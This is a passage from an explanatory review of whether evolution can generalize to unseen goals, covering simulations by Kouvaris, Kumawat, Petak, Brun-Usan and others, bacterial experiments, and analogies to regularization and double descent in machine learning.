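Kouvaris and colleagues tested conditions that resemble methods engineers use against overfitting. In one, they added a small random number to each trait's target value in every generation. The best noise level was 0.0035, compared with target values of +1 and −1. It slowed the growth of the weights and kept the test error near its minimum of 0.34 for longer, but it only delayed overfitting. The thesis reports that the weights were all smaller than in the runs without noise but had the same relative sizes.

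In the other conditions, connections reduced fitness. Fitness became

½(1 + P·S/N) − λc

where P is the adult phenotype, rescaled so that its traits lie between −1 and 1, S is the target and N is the number of traits. The cost c depends on the weights, and λ sets how much it matters. Kouvaris and colleagues compared two forms of cost, which machine-learning researchers know as L2 and L1 regularization:

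- Under L2, the cost is the average squared weight. Strengthening a weight that is already large costs a lot, but keeping a very small one costs almost nothing.
- Under L1, the cost is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Each unit of weight costs the same, so a small weight has to earn its keep at the same rate as a large one. Weights that bring too little benefit shrink to zero, which reduces the number of connections.

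| Condition | What random embryos developed into | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No noise or cost | Mostly past targets | Fell, then rose |
| Noise | Past targets, with somewhat more unseen phenotypes | Fell and stayed low for longer |
| L2 cost | Much the same as with noise | Fell, then stayed level |
| L1 cost | All eight phenotypes | Fell to zero |

Noise and the L2 cost made unseen phenotypes more common, but one member of the class was still missing and appeared only with the L1 cost. In an earlier version of their paper, Kouvaris and colleagues identify it as the phenotype in which each module is in the state it takes less often among the targets.

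The strength of the L1 penalty, λ, also mattered. Test error was zero for values of λ from about 0.15 to 0.35. When λ was much smaller, the networks overfitted. When it was 0.4, the penalty on connections outweighed their benefit, and the networks learned nothing. Noise and L2 also worked best at intermediate levels, with too little leading to overfitting and too much to underfitting.

### A worked example with three modules

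A smaller case shows why the two costs have different effects. Suppose a phenotype has three modules, each in state + or −. If phenotypes that differ only by flipping every sign count as one, there are four: +++, ++−, +−+ and −++. Selection favors the first three equally often and never favors −++.

For each pair of modules, the product of their states is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. A network records the average product for each pair.

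| Target | Modules 1 and 2 | Modules 1 and 3 | Modules 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ++− | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| +−+ | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

A phenotype's fit to this record is the sum of the three averages, each multiplied by the product of the corresponding pair of states in that phenotype. The target +++ scores 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the other two targets also score 1/3. The only unseen phenotype in the class, −++, scores −1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1, so the network is biased against it. Yet the modules are independent in the class as a whole, since including −++ would make all three averages zero.

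Suppose a weight w between two traits with average product r brings a benefit of rw − w²/2, where the second term represents diminishing returns. Without a penalty, the best weight is r. An L2 penalty of λw²/2 changes it to r/(1 + λ), which shrinks every weight by the same proportion. An L1 penalty of λ|w| reduces the size of each weight by λ and sets weights of size λ or less to zero. The table uses λ = 1 for L2 and λ = 1/2 for L1 so that both give the same weights within modules.

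| | No cost | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights within modules | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Size of weights between modules | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Score of each past target | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Score of −++ | −1 | −1/2 | 0 |

L1 removes the weak links between modules and keeps the strong ones within them, so the modules stay intact and all four phenotypes become equally easy to produce. L2 reduces the bias toward some phenotypes but doesn't change their order from easiest to hardest to produce. It can still help, because weaker weights give the embryo's own gene activity more influence over the adult.

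In this example, L1 works only if λ is between 1/3 and 1, a threefold range. The targets in the full experiment also gave averages of magnitude 1/3 between every pair of modules. There, L1 worked from a λ of about 0.15 up to a limit somewhere between 0.35 and 0.4. That is a range of roughly two and a half times, which is close to the example's threefold range given how simple the model is.

The same sum also identifies the missing phenotype. With four modules and the targets AAAA, ABBA and BBAA, each target scores 2/3. Four of the unseen phenotypes score 0, and BABA, which has the less common state in each varying module, scores −2. The sum is only a rough guide, though, because it gives those four phenotypes the same score, while Kouvaris and colleagues report that only three of them appeared with intermediate switching and no cost.

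### What a cost on connections cannot do

The three targets in the main experiment were favorable because every pair of modules matched in some targets and differed in others. Kouvaris and colleagues also examined all 65,536 possible sets of targets from the 16 phenotypes, this time counting mirror images separately. Evolving so many networks would have taken too long, so they calculated the weights with Hebb's rule.

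An L1 cost made no difference when there were only one or two targets. With a single target, every relation between traits looks permanent. With two, modules that changed together, or did not change at all, look like one larger module, and no cost on connections can separate them. L1 also had little effect with some sets of three to eight targets, probably for the same reason. When the targets included more than half of the class, a well-chosen L1 cost always gave perfect generalization.

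Some sets of 4, 8 or 12 targets gave perfect generalization even without a cost on connections. In these sets, every pair of modules probably matched exactly as often as it differed, which left no accidental relations to memorize. With four modules, this balance is possible only when the number of targets is a multiple of four.

The L1 cost also assumes that weak relations are accidental. If insects with forewings did somewhat better with antennae, L1 could remove that useful relation along with the accidental ones. We cannot tell from three past targets which relations will last. Kouvaris and colleagues therefore expect L1 to do better than L2 when the modules vary independently, and they stress that neither guarantees generalization.

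A connection cost affects current fitness. For example, a cell spends resources on making regulatory proteins, so selection can remove a connection that does not currently benefit the cell enough to justify those resources. Better generalization is then a by-product. This may also help explain why the networks that Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved under a connection cost adapted quickly.

### Does better generalization speed up adaptation?

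Producing an unseen phenotype from a random embryo is useful only if it helps a population reach that phenotype under selection. To test whether it does, Kouvaris and colleagues fixed the evolved weights, started from random gene activities, and let only G evolve toward each of the eight phenotypes. They ran each trial for up to 2,500 generations and averaged 1,000 trials for each phenotype and condition.

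Networks evolved with noise or with either cost adapted faster than networks evolved without them. L1 improved adaptation markedly, and only networks evolved with it could reach all eight phenotypes. The others never reached the missing one. A memory of past goals can therefore make a closely related goal harder to reach, though in a real population the weights would continue to evolve, so the barrier might only cause a delay.

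### Can selection favor simplicity without a cost?

Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, found that selection can disfavor excess complexity even when complexity carries no direct fitness penalty. They simulated organisms as functions that turn an environmental cue into a phenotype, and grouped the functions by their number of adjustable parameters. A rule in the environment, plus some random noise, determined the best response to each cue. There was no mutation, so selection changed only how common each function was.

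The fittest individual in any one generation usually came from the most complex class, but it had matched that generation's cue or noise by luck, so a different individual tended to be fittest each time. Over 1,000 generations, the class that took over typically had as many parameters as the environment's rule. Simpler classes could not match the rule, and more complex ones kept shifting toward whichever member had just been lucky. Rappeport and Nitzan call this disadvantage of the more complex classes "overfitness".

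When the rule itself changed often, simpler classes won. Complex classes took longer to build up their best members, and the rule changed again before they could benefit. Frequent change can therefore favor simplicity, but it can also leave organisms too simple for their environment.

Differences in what individuals experience can also help evolution generalize. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan, 2025) uses four environmental features to show why generalizing is difficult. Their average values are (2, 5, 0, 0) in one past environment, (2, 0, 5, 0) in another, and (2, 0, 0, 5) in the new one. An organism that responds equally to the second and third features scores about 3.5 in both past environments but 0 in the new one. An organism that responds only to the first feature scores 2 in all three. Selection on average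 past performance favors the organism that scored 3.5, although only the other is prepared for the new environment.

In their model, each individual meets a randomly chosen environment in every generation. Genotypes whose fitness varies widely between environments then leave a less predictable number of offspring. If f is the population's mean fitness and V the variance of fitness between environments, the effective population size is roughly

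N / (1 + V/f²)

where N is the actual number of individuals. Chance therefore has more influence while the population consists of specialists, which makes it easier for generalists to replace them. In simulations of 128 individuals, generalists became clearly more common than in a population whose members all experienced the average environment. The difference was greatest in populations of about this size.

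Ferretti and colleagues provide further evidence that randomness can favor lasting features over accidental ones. But their generalists cope with a new environment without changing, whereas Kouvaris and colleagues' networks produce different phenotypes when G changes. A population could have either ability without the other.

### Why more parameters might help

All these results fit the classical statistical idea that a model needs enough parameters to capture the pattern in its data, but with too many it also fits the noise. Frank argues that research on artificial neural networks has overturned this idea and that biologists should take notice.

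The main evidence in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) is a pattern called double descent. As a network's capacity grows, its error on new cases first falls to a minimum, then rises sharply to a peak near the point where the network has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. The error falls again when the network has far more parameters than the training data seem to require.

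An extra parameter can reduce the error. For example, suppose an output always equals the first of three inputs, but the second of two observations contains an error of 0.1.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. We then test it on a new case with inputs 1, 1 and 0, where the correct output is 1.

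- With only the first input, the best weight is 1.05. The model predicts 1.05, which is nearly right.
- With the first two inputs, a single pair of weights fits both observations exactly: 1 and 1. The model predicts 2.
- With all three inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squares is about 1, 0.01 and 0.10, and the model predicts 1.01.

The third input is unrelated to the true rule, but it helps because the model can use it to absorb the error in the second observation without giving the second input a large weight. However, a model with weights 1, 1 and 0 also fits both observations, and it still predicts 2. Extra parameters therefore help only if the learning process tends to choose the better solutions among the many that fit exactly.

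Frank combines three explanations of why this happens in large networks. Simple, smooth solutions occupy more of the space of possible parameters, so learning is more likely to find them. Spare parameters also let a network separate a real pattern from accidents in the data, which a network at the threshold has too few parameters to do. Finally, the peak arises when new cases vary in a direction in which past cases hardly varied, like the second input above. Extra parameters spread the error this causes over many small mismatches.

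In biology, the parameters are regulatory connections and the training data are past environments. Frank predicts that yeast will generalize more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than single cells, because their regulation is more complex. Double descent can also occur during training, so he predicts that older regulatory circuits will generalize better than recent ones. He thinks the number of regulatory dimensions matters more for generalization than features such as weak linkage.

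Frank tests none of these predictions in his article, which presents no new data or simulations. He relies on machine-learning research and on an analogy between learning and selection. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) extends the pattern beyond digital networks, but presents the pattern's importance in biology only as a hypothesis. Frank cites both Parter and colleagues and Kouvaris and colleagues as evidence that biological networks can generalize, but neither study compared networks of different sizes while keeping other conditions equal.

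### Can both views be right?

The two views are compatible if something also limits the weights of a large network. A cost on connections limits how many connections a network keeps and how strong they are, but not how many it could have. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) reports that regularization can reduce or remove double descent. A large network with a suitable cost could then avoid the peak in test error and still benefit from its size.

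Frank accepts that penalties on complexity smooth out the peak, but says biology tends to penalize complexity less than classical statistics does. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much regulatory connections reduce the fitness of real organisms, and he gives no measurements of this.

Simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues suggest that extra parameters alone are not enough for generalization. Their network had 16 × 16 = 256 weights, while the three targets specified only 48 trait values. By this rough count, it had about five times as many parameters as data, yet it overfitted when connections were not penalized. Only the 64 weights connecting traits within the same module were worth keeping.

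The kind of error also matters. In the calculation with three inputs, an extra parameter absorbed a random error in one observation, whereas in the example with three modules, the misleading relations were present in the past targets themselves. Giving each module more traits would add many weights, but the average product between modules would still be 1/3 in size. A preference for small weights would not remove the bias either, because it acts much like L2 regularization.

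Other simulations also suggest that excess parameters hinder generalization, but they do not show what would happen in a network with thousands of spare connections. Kouvaris reports in his thesis that when he modeled phenotypic plasticity, highly complex developmental models tended to memorize past targets and miss how the best phenotype depended on the environment. Rappeport and Nitzan's results also count as evidence against excess parameters, but their main simulations used at most nine. They also drew the same number of random functions for every class, so they sampled the larger, more complex classes more sparsely.

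There is no sign yet of double descent over evolutionary time. In the runs without a cost, test error fell and then rose, and Kouvaris and colleagues report no second fall within 150 rounds. A longer run or a larger network might show one.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by generalization. Frank mainly asks whether an evolved response works in conditions other than those it evolved in, as when an animal that has evolved to avoid rattlesnakes also avoids other snakes. Kouvaris and colleagues ask which phenotypes appear when genes vary at random. A large network might respond reliably to new conditions and still be poor at producing new phenotypes by mutation.

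A direct test would be to evolve networks of very different sizes under the same three targets, with and without a connection cost, and measure the test error in each. If the error without the cost rose with network size and then fell again, that would support Frank's argument in an evolving system. If it stayed high at every size, the cost would matter more than the number of parameters.

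## Does the effect appear in other simulated organisms?

Other kinds of simulated organism also become ready for goals they have met before, but they gain an advantage on unseen goals less often. The circuits, RNA molecules and gene networks described so far mostly evolved under goals built from shared parts. Later experiments used self-replicating programs, rows of model cells and simulated microbes, and many of the goals were related in other ways or hardly at all. These experiments suggest that a population can also cope with a new goal by mutating faster, or by having members that respond correctly to the new conditions without any mutation.

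### Programs that copy themselves

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved populations in Avida, software whose organisms are small computer programs. Each genome is a list of 100 instructions, including those that copy the list to make an offspring. Copying errors replace one instruction with another. Selection acts through reproduction speed rather than a scoring formula. An organism that performs a rewarded logical task gets more computing time and so reproduces faster, and its offspring replace others in a world that holds 22,500 organisms. Each task requires several instructions in the right order, and AND requires at least nine.

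The environment had two states. State A rewarded three tasks, including NOT and AND, and penalized three others, including NAND. State B did the reverse, so an organism suited to one state did badly in the other. Some populations stayed in one state throughout, while others switched between the two about every 3, 30 or 300 generations. Another group faced a new random selection of rewarded and penalized tasks about every 30 generations.

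After about 30,000 generations, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common genotype from each population and made every mutant with one or two changed instructions, which came to more than three million per genotype. They counted the mutants whose phenotype exactly suited the other state. The table gives medians over 20 populations.

| Environment | Mutants suited to the other state |
|---|---|
| Constant, state A | 1 |
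| Constant, state B | 0 |
| Switching about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switching about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Random tasks, about every 30 generations | 16 |

At the mutation rate used, about one offspring in 220 carries exactly two mutations. If a whole population had the typical genotype from the 30-generation regime, about 1.5 percent of these double mutants would suit the other state, so by a rough calculation one or two would appear in every generation. If only one double mutant in three million were suitable, one would appear only about once in 30,000 generations, which is the length of the whole experiment.

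The mutants also reflected which tasks the environment had rewarded together. For each pair of tasks x and y, Kumawat and colleagues calculated

log₂[P(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −log₂ P(x,y)

where p is the fraction of double mutants that perform one task and P the fraction that perform both. The result is 0 if the tasks occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. If 10 percent of mutants perform each task and 5 percent perform both, it is about 0.54. They added the results for all 15 pairs, reversing the sign for tasks rewarded in different states. The median total was 10.28 for genotypes from the 30-generation regime and 3.43 for those from constant state A. Mutations in the first group therefore tended to add or remove tasks in the sets that selection had rewarded.

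Kumawat and colleagues traced each final genotype back through its ancestors and found that the number of mutants suited to state B was already high before the environment switched to B. This method includes only lineages that survived to the end of the run, which may explain the apparent anticipation. A lineage that could not produce such mutants would have been less likely to survive the switch and leave descendants.

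Avida has a very different genetic code and no set fitness formula, yet these results reproduce the memory that Parter and colleagues found. The results differ on robustness, because the varying-goal populations in the 2008 study were less robust to mutation than the fixed-goal ones, but Avida genotypes with more mutants suited to the other state did not have significantly fewer mutants that kept the present phenotype.

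### A higher mutation rate

These runs kept the mutation rate at 0.001 per copied instruction. In a second set, each offspring inherited its parent's rate with a small random change, so the rate could evolve. In populations that started at 0.001, the rate fell to about 0.0000074 in constant state A but only to 0.00092 when the state switched every 30 generations, which is about 125 times as high. In populations that started at 0.0001, the rate fell to 0.000016 in constant state A but nearly doubled under switching.

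Mutation rates fell in constant environments, probably because selection favors accurate copying when a well-adapted organism has little to gain from mutation and much to lose. After the environment switches, the lineages that adapt first tend to be ones that mutate often. Avida organisms reproduce asexually, so a high mutation rate stays in the same genome as the useful mutations it has produced and spreads with them. But when the environment switched every three generations, the mutation rate fell as it did in constant environments.

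Kumawat and colleagues then placed evolved genotypes in an environment that rewarded 127 tasks, none of them among the original six. They counted the tasks that descendants performed after another 30,000 generations. They also transferred mutation rates between the two sets of runs to separate the effect of the mutation rate from that of the rest of the genome.

| Source of genotypes | Mutation rate in the new environment | Did the past environment make a difference? |
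|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate runs | 0.001 | No |
| Evolving-rate runs | The rate they had evolved | Yes |
| Fixed-rate runs | Average rates from the evolving-rate runs | Yes |
| Evolving-rate runs | 0.001 | No |

With their evolved mutation rates, genotypes from the 30-generation regime gained a median of 42.3 new tasks, and those from the 3-generation regime gained 17.9. The original ancestor gained 30. In the transplants, these differences appeared when the mutation rates differed and disappeared when the rates were equal, which shows that the mutation rate caused them.

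Past environments therefore affected evolvability in two ways. Prepared mutations helped populations adapt to goals that returned, and a higher mutation rate helped them adapt to new ones. A higher rate is not facilitated variation, because it produces more harmful mutants as well as more useful ones. Mutation hotspots in bacteria limit this harm by raising the rate only at certain places in the genome.

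A difference in mutation rate cannot explain the circuit results of Parter and colleagues, because all their circuit populations had the same fixed rate.

### Does the Avida result contradict the 2008 finding?

At equal mutation rates, Avida organisms with a history of switching had no advantage on unseen tasks, whereas circuits with a varied history adapted faster to many unseen goals. The two results are compatible if the 127 tasks were outside the language of the earlier goals. Parter and colleagues also found no advantage for random goals outside the language, and the Avida test is more like that control than like their tests with related goals.

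The two Avida states also offered little structure to learn. In the circuit experiments, each switch changed only one part of the goal, so selection favored genomes that could change one part at a time. In Avida, all six tasks switched together, so a population could learn that the tasks came in two sets of three, but not that they could vary independently. Kouvaris and colleagues found the same limit in gene networks. With only two past targets, modules that always changed together looked like one larger module.

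A new-combination goal in Avida would reward a mixture of the two sets, such as NOT, AND and NAND. States A and B are only two of the 20 ways to choose three of the six tasks. Genotypes that had alternated between A and B might even be slow to reach the other 18, because their mutations tend to change tasks in the old sets. Kumawat and colleagues placed evolved genotypes under random combinations of the six tasks, but the advantage they report is across different rates of switching.

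Populations that evolved under random combinations had a history more like modularly varying goals. Each of the six tasks could be rewarded or penalized, giving 64 possible goals made of the same subgoals. The typical genotype from this regime had only 16 mutants suited to state B, but this count understates how ready it was to adapt, because going from A to B changes all six tasks at once, while a random switch changes three on average. Surviving lineages in this regime consistently matched each new goal within about ten generations.

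Even so, that speed is not evidence of generalization, because each of the 64 goals came up about 16 times over the roughly 1,000 switches. Withholding some combinations during evolution and presenting them at the end would test whether these populations had learned to treat the tasks as separate parts.

The comparison also does not show whether earlier evolution gave all the populations a shared benefit. Even those in constant environments had evolved to perform logical tasks, and some of the instructions they used might help with new tasks. Such a benefit would not appear as a difference between regimes. The statistical comparison also used the number of tasks performed after 30,000 generations, whereas the circuits' advantage was in how soon a population reached a single goal. An advantage in speed could disappear over such a long run.

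The Avida result is therefore consistent with the 2008 finding, but it limits how far that finding can be generalized, because a genome can have tens of thousands of mutants suited to one alternative goal without being any better prepared for goals in general.

### Pairs of goals that help and pairs that mislead

Most studies of this kind use only one or a few pairs of environments. In *The variability of evolvability*, Csenge Petak and colleagues used 105 pairs to find out how much the result depends on which pair is chosen. Each individual was a ring of 22 cells that all contained the same gene regulatory network, and neighboring cells exchanged signals. At each step of development, the activity of one gene across the cells formed a new row, and the successive rows made up the two-dimensional pattern that was the phenotype.

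Petak and colleagues generated the target patterns with cellular automata, rules that set each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its two neighbors. Under rule 50, for example, a cell turns on if it was off and at least one neighbor was on, and otherwise it is off, so the row 00100 becomes 01010 and then 10101. They chose 15 of the 256 possible rules and combined each with seven pairs of starting rows. Each pair gave two targets, and the target switched between them every 300 generations for 10,000 generations. Each individual began its development from the same starting row as the current target.

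Switching between targets raised the best fitness populations reached on some pairs of targets and lowered it on others. Rules 54 and 122 show why. With rule 54, many mutants of networks adapted to one target were fitter than their parents under the other target. With rule 122, evolution toward one target led populations to a plateau where most mutations didn't affect fitness under the other. Evolving toward the second target was harder from there than from random networks. Petak and colleagues describe such populations as deceived by the first environment.

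Neither the difficulty of the targets nor how much they overlapped predicted these effects. The benefit of switching targets also came from more than dislodging populations from poor solutions. Periodically adding extra mutations while keeping the target constant improved fitness on 13 of 15 targets, but the targets that gained most from the extra mutations were not those that gained most from switching.

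For a closer analysis, they used 15 pairs, one for each rule. On two pairs, from rules 30 and 54, mutations became increasingly likely to be useful after a switch, which is the kind of readiness that Parter and colleagues found. On many pairs, evolvability did not increase by any measure. These results depend partly on the model, in which only the fittest tenth of each generation reproduced, but they show that regular switching between two related goals is not enough to produce readiness.

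The effect of one past goal on the next can be equally uneven. In *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments*, Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos (2012) simulated microbes that received two signals from their surroundings. Food appeared some time after certain combinations of the signals, following a logical rule such as AND, OR or XOR. The microbes needed a protein to use the food, and making it took energy, so they did best if they made it only when food was coming. The table shows the average time to reach a good match with a rule, measured in epochs, each a full cycle of signals. The last three columns exclude the time spent evolving under the earlier rule.

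| Rule to learn | From unevolved microbes | After OR | After XOR | After AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 5,241 | 210 | – | 4,891 |
| OR | 1,179 | – | 42 | More than 4,000 |
| AND | 39 | 17 | 250 | – |

Only 26 of 64 populations learned XOR directly. When populations evolved under OR first, two-thirds succeeded, and the total time fell to 1,389 epochs, including the time spent on OR. But evolving under AND first made OR much harder to learn. The microbes rewired their AND response into one that caught only some of the food, and a complete OR response took about another 1,000 epochs to evolve.

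XOR can be divided into two simpler rules, one requiring the first signal without the second and the other requiring the second without the first. Microbes that had evolved under one of these rules took 240 epochs to learn XOR, about as long as those from OR. OR is not one of the two parts, but it gives the same output as XOR for three of the four signal combinations. Similar outputs can therefore help even when the earlier rule is not a module of the new one. Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos moved each population from one rule to another without switching back and forth, so their results concern the effect of a particular past goal, not what a population can learn from repeated change.

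### Adapting by mutation or by response

In two of the 15 pairs that Petak and colleagues examined closely, from rules 50 and 70, populations coped with switching through phenotypic plasticity, meaning that a single genotype produced either target pattern depending on the starting row. Some of these networks also produced the right pattern from new starting rows. Petak and colleagues only give examples of this, so it is unclear how common it was.

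A network can handle a new starting row if it has evolved something close to the rule, but not if it has only stored two patterns. The two targets share this rule, while their particular rows came about by chance in the population's history. With 22 cells there are about four million possible starting rows, so the two examples are a tiny fraction of those a network that has evolved the rule might handle.

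These networks generalize through plasticity rather than mutation. As plasticity evolved, the share of offspring fitter than their parent after a switch fell, because the parent already fitted the new target. A test that counted only useful mutations would have missed this ability. The Avida organisms, by contrast, could not sense the state of their environment, so they could adapt to a switch only by mutating.

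In *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells*, Cuypers, Rutten and Hogeweg (2017) evolved cells to keep two internal molecules at constant levels while the outside supply of a resource varied more than a hundredfold. They then changed how fast the resource leaked into the cell, how fast proteins broke down and how efficiently the cell converted the resource into energy. Fitness dropped to nearly zero, but more than 80 percent of populations recovered within 1,000 generations, much faster than they had originally evolved this regulation. How often the environment changes also affects whether populations come to rely on mutation or plasticity.

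These conditions were new, but the internal levels the cells had to maintain were the same as before. Selection for coping with changes within a lifetime had also made it easier for mutations to restore fitness, which resembles the by-product that Gerhart and Kirschner proposed. But the four strains came from populations that had already evolved working regulation, and they were compared with cells that began without it. The comparison shows that having such regulation helps, but it doesn't test whether evolving under changing goals helps more than evolving under a fixed one.

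Cuypers and colleagues then switched the cells between the old and new conditions every 1,000 generations. Over time, the successful lineages needed fewer mutations to recover. In one of the new environments, the share of recoveries that needed only point mutations, without duplicating or deleting genes, rose from 10 to 50 percent. Yet most populations failed to recover from at least one switch. After a failure, only 55 percent recovered from the next switch, compared with 93 percent after a success. Cuypers and colleagues suggest that the failing lineages had lost the regulation that made quick recovery possible. When conditions changed more often, populations also evolved plasticity, but this took much longer than evolving the ability to adapt readily through mutation.

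Memory based on mutation can also be a step toward plasticity. *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* describes simulations in which a sensor gene came to switch development between two targets. When the environment changed every 10,000 generations, the network first evolved so that a few mutations could change its phenotype from one target to the other. At this stage it already had a stable pattern of gene activity for each target, but development always led to the one that suited the current environment. The sensor later evolved to push development toward either pattern. Both targets were familiar by then, so this plasticity was evidence of memory, not generalization.

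Plasticity can also prepare a population for conditions it has not met. Van Gestel and Weissing (2016), in *Regulatory mechanisms link phenotypic plasticity to evolvability*, simulated how bacteria regulate spore formation. When a gene network controlled it, many different strategies evolved, each already suited to a different set of conditions the bacteria had not met. Populations adapted to the same past conditions can therefore differ in which new conditions they can handle, depending on how their networks produce the response.

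### Inferring a whole rule from part of it

*How to fit in* (Brun-Usan, Thies and Watson) is the most detailed study of generalization through plasticity. It treats a cell's response to its surroundings as a truth table. Each cue is either present or absent, and the phenotype is whether one gene is on or off. With three cues, the table has eight rows. Brun-Usan and colleagues ask what the cell will do in the remaining rows if selection has acted on only some of them.

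The cell's response comes from a gene regulatory network with weights B_ij. The activity g_i of gene i changes during development according to

dg_i/dt = R(h_i) / (1 + R(h_i)) − 0.1 g_i, where h_i = Σ_j B_ij g_j + E_i

E_i is +1 or −1 if the gene senses a cue and 0 if it does not. R(h) equals h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, so gene activity never becomes negative. The fraction in the equation levels off as regulation gets stronger, and the last term represents decay. Evolution changes the weights at random and keeps each change that doesn't lower the number of correct responses.

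Brun-Usan and colleagues measure the complexity of a response rule by how little any single cue reveals about the correct response:

Ω = 1 − max_i I(P;E_i) / H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of the response over all rows of the table, and I(P;E_i) is the mutual information between the response and cue i. If the response copies one cue, that cue fully determines the response, so Ω is 0. For XOR with two cues, neither cue alone gives any information about the response, so Ω is 1. For AND, H(P) is about 0.81 bits and each cue provides about 0.31 bits, so Ω is about 0.62.

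Brun-Usan and colleagues found that most of about 100,000 random networks did not respond to the cues at all. Among those that did, complex rules were about a tenth as common as simple ones, although similar numbers of each exist. Evolution could still produce XOR when selection acted on every row of its truth table, but it took longer and needed larger networks. Networks also evolved from complex rules to simple ones faster than from simple to complex.

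An example with two cues shows how this bias fills in missing information. Suppose selection has acted only when cue 1 was present. It favored turning the gene off if cue 2 was also present and on if cue 2 was absent. Four rules fit this experience:

| Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Not cue 2 | XOR | NAND | Cue 1 and not cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Present | Absent | On | On | On | On |
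| Absent | Present | Off | On | On | Off |
| Absent | Absent | On | Off | On | Off |
| Complexity Ω | | 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A network that follows the simplest of these rules turns the gene on whenever cue 2 is absent. It responds correctly in both unseen rows if that rule is right, in neither if the right rule is XOR, and in one if it is either of the other two. Averaged over all four rules, the network does no better than guessing, so the bias toward simplicity helps only if the right rules tend to be simple.

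The same pattern appeared in the simulations. Brun-Usan and colleagues evolved networks of 12 genes on a random selection of rows from the eight-row table for three cues, then tested them on all eight. The networks filled in the missing rows better than chance when the rule was simple and worse than chance when it was complex. The difference from chance was greatest when the networks had evolved on half of the rows.

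A penalty on connections strengthened the bias. It made networks better at filling in simple rules and worse at complex ones, but when the penalty was too high, they could no longer follow even simple rules. L1 and L2 penalties had similar effects, whereas the networks of Kouvaris and colleagues needed L1 to remove the weak connections between modules. Here a network only had to settle on a simple response, and weakening its connections may be enough for that.

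Brun-Usan and colleagues also applied the idea to a model embryo of 1,250 cells. Three chemical signals varied across the embryo, and each cell turned a gene on or off depending on their combination, which produced a pattern of segments. Networks that had evolved with only some of the signal combinations still produced a recognizable version of the pattern, and it was more accurate than random responses to the missing combinations would have made it. This was an easy case, because the rule they give for the pattern is logically equivalent to requiring just two of the three signals.

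They argue that real embryos may present mostly easy cases. Early multicellular organisms evolved their own system of signals between cells, so they did not have to adapt to an existing one. If gene networks tend to produce simple responses, the patterns that evolved would have been ones simple responses could build. The bias and the problem could plausibly have come to match in this way, but the simulations do not test this because they kept the signals and the target pattern fixed.

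Their networks generalize in a different sense from the circuits of Parter and colleagues. A network that fills in a missing row responds correctly to new conditions immediately, without further mutation or selection, but its response is one of two phenotypes it can already produce, on or off. A circuit that adapts to an unseen goal has to compute a function that no earlier circuit in its lineage needed, and it does so through new mutations.

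The circuits' advantage came from a history of goals with shared parts, whereas even random gene networks were biased toward simple responses. Past selection determined which simple rule the cells followed, but it did not create the bias. To test whether evolution can create such a bias, researchers could evolve some networks under a series of simple rules and others under a series of complex ones, then give both groups part of a new rule. If the second group filled in complex rules better than the first, its history would have changed how it generalizes.

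## What do living organisms and trained materials show?

Bacteria and simulated materials can develop a memory of conditions they have repeatedly met. The best evidence from living organisms comes from bacteria that evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates easily between two states. No experiment has tested whether a history of goals with shared parts also prepares an organism for a goal it has never met. Studies of gene regulation and ants provide indirect evidence that organisms can be ready for such goals, but the results have simpler explanations.

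### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that takes two forms in an unshaken tube of broth. One form overproduces cellulose and grows as a mat at the surface, while the other makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favor the other. Mats give cellulose-free mutants a place to colonize, and cellulose-free cells use up the oxygen in the broth, which favors mutants that can form a mat at the surface.

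The researchers forced lineages to alternate between these forms. They grew mat-formers for six days, spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the cellulose-free form. They used one such colony to start the next tube, where the lineage had three days to produce mat-formers again. Because every round began with a single colony, each switch required a new mutation. If one of the eight lineages in a population failed to produce the required form in time, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Selection therefore favored fast-growing cells within each tube and, over many rounds, lineages that switched reliably.

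Two of the four populations evolved defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates across the genome 300-fold and 350-fold, a more extreme version of what happened in Avida. A third died out at the 48th switch. Only one evolved a readiness specific to its two goals, over 80 switches.

In that population, Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes. Many different mutations could switch a cell from one form to the other, but mutations in a single regulatory gene came to account for 306 of the 520 switches they traced. Cells with a working copy of this gene make no cellulose, and cells without one form mats. In 186 of the 306 cases, the mutation added or removed copies of a seven-nucleotide sequence near the start of the gene.

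Cells read a gene in groups of three nucleotides, so one extra copy of this seven-nucleotide sequence shifts every later group and disables the gene. Removing the copy restores the gene, and so does adding two more, because three extra copies make 21 nucleotides, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences also tend to slip out of alignment when a cell replicates its DNA, which adds or removes copies, and this happens more often when there are more repeats. One extra copy raised the rate of such mutations about 150-fold, and with five extra copies the rate was more than 10,000 times that of the ancestor. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that died out at each switch fell from 26 to 10 percent.

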